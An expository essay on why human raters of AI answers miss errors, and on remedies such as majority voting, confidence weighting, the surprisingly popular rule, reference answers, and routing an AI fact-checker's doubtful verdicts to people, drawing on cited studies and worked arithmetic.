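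A model that learns from raters may also learn their mistakes. Sinha and Pandey trained a model to predict which of the accounting system's choices bookkeepers would confirm. Among the 20% of transactions it rated least likely to be confirmed, bookkeepers had corrected 92.5%. But if bookkeepers regularly confirm a certain kind of error, the model will predict that they will confirm it again. A company that used those predictions to decide what to recheck would miss those errors.

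### When the second verdict repeats the first

People often contradict themselves when they label the same item again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label the same 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included deciding whether a text was offensive and whether one statement followed from another. The workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time, with individuals ranging from 67.5% to 81.5%. In the earlier *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had people label hate speech twice and found almost the same figure, 74.5%.

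Earlier annotators had disagreed about all 200 items, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary material. The researchers had no reference verdicts, so they can't say whether the second labels were better than the first.

Where each item does have one right verdict out of two, some simple arithmetic shows what scoring twice can reveal. Whenever a rater's verdict changes, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. So, averaged over both rounds:

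error rate = ½ × (share of verdicts that changed) + (share wrong both times)

On the offensiveness task, which had two labels, raters changed 25.6% of their labels the second time. If every text had a right label, one label in each changed pair was wrong, so at least 12.8% of the labels across both rounds were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because this comparison can't detect a wrong label that a rater gave twice.

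Suppose two raters each score the same 100 answers twice and get about 25 wrong each time. The first is careless and has a 25% chance of misjudging any answer in either round. The second believes a wrong rule that produces the same 20 errors in both rounds, and also makes about five random errors per round on the other 80 answers.

| Per 100 answers | Careless rater | Rater with a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
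| Wrong verdicts in each round | 25 | 25 |
| Verdicts that change | 38 | 9 |
| Wrong in both rounds | 6 | 20 |

If an expert settled every answer on which a rater's verdict changed, the careless rater's errors would fall from 25 to 6, while the second rater's would fall only to 20, as we would expect under the misconception account. Yet the second rater seems far more dependable, and a company that judged raters by their consistency would prefer them.

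A changed verdict is only a sign of doubt, and someone still has to decide which verdict was right. Always keeping the second verdict would not make the careless rater more accurate unless they read more carefully the second time or had learned something in between, as the proof students did from their teacher's questions.

In two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues describe, people also became less consistent as the time between judgments grew, over minutes to days in one study and from a week to a month in the other. A rater who scores an answer again after ten minutes may remember the first score, in which case the agreement means very little. Researchers seldom measure how well annotators agree with themselves. Among more than 80,000 publications in the main archive of computational linguistics, Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 that reported it.

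With several annotators and two rounds of annotation, researchers can try to separate items that are hard for everyone from lasting differences between people, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) does with data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues. A lasting difference may be a reasonable reading of the question or an error the person will never find alone, and repetition can't show which it is.

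A second check by the same rater therefore helps most with verdicts that were hasty or already in doubt, and with mistakes that have visible consequences, such as an impossible number. It helps least when a wrong verdict makes sense to the rater. In Selden and Selden's study, one student read the argument for the converse twice and discussed the arguments with her teacher, but still accepted it at the end. She wrote beside it that it was the easiest for her to understand.

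## Tests of ways to catch the errors raters miss

When raters can't find an error by rechecking their work, a company can use their doubts to decide which verdicts to trust, ask more people, or give the rater new information. Each remedy relies on an assumption about what raters know about their own mistakes, and works badly when that assumption is false.

### Dropping or down-weighting unsure verdicts

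The easiest remedy is to ask raters how sure they are and discard the verdicts they doubt. Suppose again that a rater gets 75 of 100 verdicts right and marks 30 as unsure, including 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Discarding the 30 unsure verdicts raises accuracy from 75% to 86% but leaves those answers without a score.

Discarding the verdicts that raters doubt improves accuracy whenever they doubt a larger share of their wrong verdicts (here 60%) than of their right ones (here 20%). It would have helped with the photographs in Tan and colleagues' study, but not with the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study, who were equally sure whether they were right or wrong. If raters are surer when they are wrong, as Koriat's students were on misleading questions, discarding doubtful verdicts lowers accuracy. Discarding them also removes mostly answers that are hard to judge, so a developer who tests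 a model on the rest will overestimate it.

Confidence weighting counts every verdict but gives confident ones more weight. Suppose five raters judge an answer, and each vote is worth the number of points by which the rater's confidence exceeds 50%. If two raters say "correct" at 95% and three say "incorrect" at 55%, "correct" wins by 90 points to 15. The same votes and confidence ratings could come from two raters who know the subject and three who are guessing, in which case weighting corrects the majority's error, or from two raters who share a misconception, in which case it overturns a majority that was right.

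In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proved more generally that no rule using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Weighting votes by confidence can still help on average. On the 290 questions for which they measured confidence, their published comparisons imply that weighted votes produced about 15% fewer errors than simple majorities.

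Weighting by confidence also gives more influence to raters who habitually report high confidence. In the example above, a rater who always says 95% has nine times the influence of one who always says 55%. Comparing each confidence rating with that rater's own average would remove this advantage.

### Asking several raters

Majority voting doesn't require raters to have any insight into their errors, but it does require them to make different ones. If five raters work independently and each has a 75% chance of being right on every item, the chance that at least three are right is:

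P(majority right) = 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five are right.

Real raters gained much less in a study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They recruited 475 people online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The raters could search the web, and the reference verdict was the majority view of three people trained in fact-checking. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. With about 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same round without explaining the difference, but that is also below 90%.)

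The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as wrong, so some of the recorded errors were expressions of doubt. They also counted tied votes as "inaccurate". But such a shortfall usually occurs mainly because raters are more likely to be right on some items than on others.

Suppose five raters know the answers to the same half of a set of two-choice items and guess on the other half. Each rater is right 75% of the time on average, and so is their majority vote, because the majority of five random guesses is right only half the time.

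Shared errors have a similar effect. Suppose each rater has a 90% chance of being right on 80 ordinary items, but only a 15% chance on 20 misleading ones. Their average accuracy is again 75%. A majority of five will be right on about 99% of the ordinary items and 3% of the misleading ones, or about 80% overall. Hiring more raters won't raise this, since larger majorities get the misleading items wrong even more reliably. These invented numbers give a result close to Jain and colleagues', but many other mixtures would too.

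Prelec and colleagues found a clear case of voting making errors worse when they asked art professionals to guess the price range of 90 artworks. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Most artworks are cheap, so guessing low is sensible when you don't recognise one. But a vote counts that shared background knowledge once for every voter, so it outweighs whatever a few people noticed about the particular work.

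### Asking raters what other raters will say

Prelec and colleagues proposed a different way to count votes, the "surprisingly popular" rule. Each person gives a verdict and predicts how the rest of the group will vote. The winner is the answer that gets more votes than the group predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes. Suppose that 60 people in a group of 100 say yes and expect 90% of the group to agree with them. The 40 who say no know about Harrisburg and realise that many people don't, so they expect 75% of the group to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is:

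0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% = 84%

Only 60% actually said yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins.

This method can work even when the people who are wrong have no doubts. It requires the people who are right to know that others will be wrong, and Mata and colleagues found this awareness in people who reject a tempting answer. Confidence couldn't have settled the real Philadelphia question, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

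Across 490 items, including skin lesions judged by dermatologists, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general-knowledge questions, which Prelec and colleagues gave to workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. For 81% of those questions, the workers on average predicted a fairly even split, between 40% and 60%. When people expect an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is nearly always the majority answer.

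Raters of AI answers may have the same difficulty. It is easy to predict that people will wrongly answer Philadelphia, but much harder to predict how colleagues will judge a paragraph about tax law. The rule also works only if somebody in the group knows the truth, and Prelec and colleagues accept that it can't go beyond the evidence people have. It is less precise in small groups too, since one person in a group of five moves the vote by 20 percentage points.

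### A second chance with a reference answer

Raters may correct themselves if they see another answer after giving their own. Shah and Zhou (2016), in *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again*, designed a two-stage task based on this idea. A worker answers, sees a reference answer that may be wrong, and can then change their own answer. The aim was to catch silly mistakes, which workers can recognise once prompted to look.

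Paying workers only for the final answer lets them click anything in the first stage and copy the reference in the second. Shah and Zhou devised payment rules under which honest answers in both stages earn the most, and proved that the rules discourage both random clicking and copying. Their evidence that this improves data came from numerical experiments rather than from real workers.

Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues (2018) tested the two-stage task on real workers in Japan, for a flat payment of about $1 (*An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction*). In their first experiment, 196 people matched photographs of birds to one of four similar species. Half of them saw their own answer again and could change it. The other half also saw an answer from one of the most accurate workers. Accuracy rose clearly in the group that saw another worker's answer, but a second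 look alone made no detectable difference.

In the second experiment, 191 workers had to identify which of four famous artists had painted a picture. Seeing correct reference answers improved their accuracy, but seeing random ones didn't. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have copied the correct answers. But random answers didn't lower accuracy, so workers weren't copying whatever they saw.

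Good references help, but a company that had one for every item would hardly need the raters. More usefully, workers who saw good references on the bird task also did slightly better on later birds without help. If that carries over to rating, a company could pay for references on a small share of the answers and improve the scores on the rest. But the gain came after 56 practice items, on a task that people learn by looking at examples. Learning to recognise wrong medical advice probably takes more than seeing which answers were right.

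### Showing people how they did

Feedback can also target how people judge their own performance. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI system that was right two-thirds of the time. They chose an answer, saw the AI's choice, and could then switch. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

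People who overestimated their score were less willing to take the AI's advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time on average, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score exactly. This suggests that people who overrate their own judgment may reject good advice, though rejecting the advice may also have led them to overestimate their score.

About half the participants then took a four-question tutorial that gave the right answers and explained why their own wrong choices were wrong. Everyone answered six more questions with AI advice. These are the results for the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial:

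| First estimate | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 50 | 46% | 51% |
| Too low | 37 | 73% | 55% |

The average error in their estimates also fell, from 1.67 questions to 1.14. He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial made people's self-assessments more accurate but harmed those who had underestimated themselves, perhaps by making them overconfident or by showing them that the AI made mistakes.

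Regression to the mean could explain much of this. On a six-question test, people who underestimate their score have often made some lucky guesses, and they are unlikely to be as lucky on the next six. Both groups moved towards 57%, the average for all participants over the two sets. The analysis also left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the average error had more room to fall than to rise.

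The fairer comparison, between people who took the tutorial and people who didn't, showed no significant difference in accuracy on the second set. The tutorial may therefore harm people who underestimate themselves and help people who overestimate themselves, but neither effect is established.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tests more directly whether feedback improves insight. Its 704 participants were in five groups, some of which received "metacognitive feedback". At the end, participants predicted their score on a six-question test and rated their confidence in each answer. Neither the accuracy of their predictions nor the AUC of their confidence differed significantly between groups. All five groups underestimated their scores by half a question to one question.

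Six answers per person give a very rough AUC, however, and the study had to exclude people who got everything right or everything wrong. With around 80 people left per group, it could easily have missed an AUC difference of 0.05.

### Sending an AI's doubtful verdicts to people

An AI system's uncertainty is also useful. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

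On its own, the AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, which was better than the human majority. But people did better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, so the researchers sent those to people and let the AI decide the other 1,638.

| | The 280 doubtful sentences | All 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Majority of people, without help | 71.3% | 80.6% |
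| AI, with doubtful sentences sent to people without help | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| AI, with doubtful sentences sent to people who saw its evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Sending sentences to people this way works as long as they do better than the AI where the AI is unsure, even if they can't tell which of their own verdicts are wrong. The raters reported their confidence on a four-point scale, but the researchers didn't analyse it, so it isn't known whether sending the raters' own doubtful verdicts elsewhere would have helped.

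Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so routing would probably do slightly worse on new sentences. Routing also missed roughly 125 of the fact-checker's errors, more than half of the total. The fact-checker's confidence on those sentences was high enough that nobody rechecked them, just as nobody rechecks the errors that a human rater fails to flag.

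### What happens when raters see the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output to find out what kind of help works best on the doubtful sentences. The table compares three groups. The 45% is an estimate based on that group's overall accuracy.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
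| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, the AI's reasoning and its verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall, despite repeated warnings that it could be misleading. Also showing them the AI's confidence score didn't solve the problem. Evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, probably because raters still had to reach a conclusion themselves.

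In another group, raters saw one AI argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". They didn't adopt the AI's errors, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, no better than raters without help. The researchers suspect that the amount of text discouraged them.

Paying raters a bonus for accuracy didn't help much either. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Among raters working without help, those offered the bonus were right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those who weren't, a difference that could be chance. Raters offered the bonus also still followed the AI's wrong verdicts.

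In a later round with the same pool of raters, individuals without help were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. They may have learned from doing the task, or the better raters may have been more likely to return. Evidence no longer helped them significantly. Seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Following the AI is more likely to hurt raters who have become better than it on these sentences.

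This also casts doubt on the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from raters in the first round, and the 91.3% came from a later round that was open to people who had already taken part. In the last round, the same routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. Much of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice. The comparison in the table is sounder because its groups worked over the same period and shared no raters.

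### Errors that people catch in an AI's work

Whether people catch an AI's error depends heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could choose the mistakes.

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counted as a company's emissions, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen, because they also had to recognize when the rules applied. Each person saw only ten tables, so one or two difficult ones may have had a large effect on the 31% figure.

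Participants could also misjudge a correct suggestion. One table required them to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. The AI's figure was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it.

In a study by Beck and colleagues, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their verdict was right or wrong, so working time didn't show which verdicts needed rechecking. The researchers offered half the participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this made no difference. They suggest that people were already trying their best or thought the bonus was out of reach.

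People with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer of its errors, though they also rejected more of its correct suggestions. Rejecting more suggestions helps when an AI is often wrong, as it was here in four of the seven tables that counted, but it could easily reduce accuracy when nearly every suggestion is right.

Participants rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure after each rejection. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed (68%, compared with 66% when they didn't have to supply a figure). A company that mainly wants to keep raters from accepting wrong suggestions should still avoid asking for extra work only when a rater objects.

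In *EduPanel*, experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos were better at recognising errors than at acting on them. The 12 experts scored 12 videos alone before seeing the AI's scores, which included 26 planted errors. In 77% of comparisons, the experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct AI score. But they caught only 29% of two-point errors on the five-point scale, and 55% of four-point errors, the largest possible.

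The raters changed few of their own scores, revising 17% when the AI was right and 21% when its score was a planted error. But on ratings without planted errors, their average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. The researcher who set the reference had read the AI's comments, which favours the AI. The gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' first scores. No group scored the videos twice without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

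### Self-estimates after using AI

Help from an AI can improve people's work without improving their judgment of it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, using logic problems like those in the US law school entrance test. In the first experiment, people who used a language model scored about three points above the usual level for the test but overestimated their scores by about four points.

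*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) also reports that the usual pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves the most, flattened or disappeared among people using AI. This can happen even if the weaker participants understand their limits no better. When everyone relies on the same system, their scores depend less on their own skill, so they can all overestimate themselves by a similar amount. Raters who work with an AI assistant may therefore be no better at estimating their own accuracy, even if their ratings are more accurate.

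### Using an AI as the checker

A company could avoid these complications by having an AI check every score, which sometimes finds errors that people miss. One of the videos in *EduPanel* placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The AI caught this error, while all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A company could ask raters to report such doubts and then act on them.

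An AI's verdict is a poor reference for checking raters, especially when they are scoring AI work, because language models tend to favour their own output. If a model with this tendency checked the ratings of its own answers, a rater who rightly marked down a flawed answer would seem wrong, and one who was fooled by it would seem accurate.

Models can also have milder biases that affect every score. The AI in *EduPanel* overrated things that depended on the picture by an average of 0.67 points, and things it could judge from the words by 0.24. With a different model, the same set-up had almost no average bias on either. A checker trained on raters' past decisions, like Sinha and Pandey's, may also have learned the raters' mistakes.

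An AI's objection is more useful as a reason to look again than as a ruling on who was right. The rater, or someone who knows more, can then check the quoted source or the worked step.

### Which remedy suits which cause

Inattention is the easiest cause of error to deal with, because the rater already knows enough to fix the mistake. Raters tend to slip on different items, so a majority vote removes most of these errors. A reference answer or a query from an AI should be enough to make a rater notice the rest. Promising more money is less reliable. It didn't raise overall accuracy in Jain and colleagues' study or in Beck and colleagues', perhaps because most participants were already paying attention.

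Raters who know too little about the subject need information. Evidence helped the less practised raters in Jain and colleagues' study, but adding more raters doesn't help if they are all guessing. Raters who realise when they are guessing can flag those answers for an expert. Feedback on their overall performance is a poor substitute for teaching them the subject, and if they are shown an AI's verdict, they will mostly copy it.

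All of these checks can miss a misconception that many raters share. The majority is wrong, weighting votes by confidence may make the result worse, and raters who review their verdicts see no reason to change them. The surprisingly popular rule can help if a minority knows the truth and knows that it is a minority. Otherwise, someone outside the group has to find the error by checking verdicts that nobody has questioned.

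A company that sends its expert only split votes and doubtful scores will never find the errors that raters agree on and feel sure about. It should also send a random sample of unanimous, confident verdicts. If 3% of those are wrong, an expert who checks 100 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and can then search for other answers that contain the same mistake.
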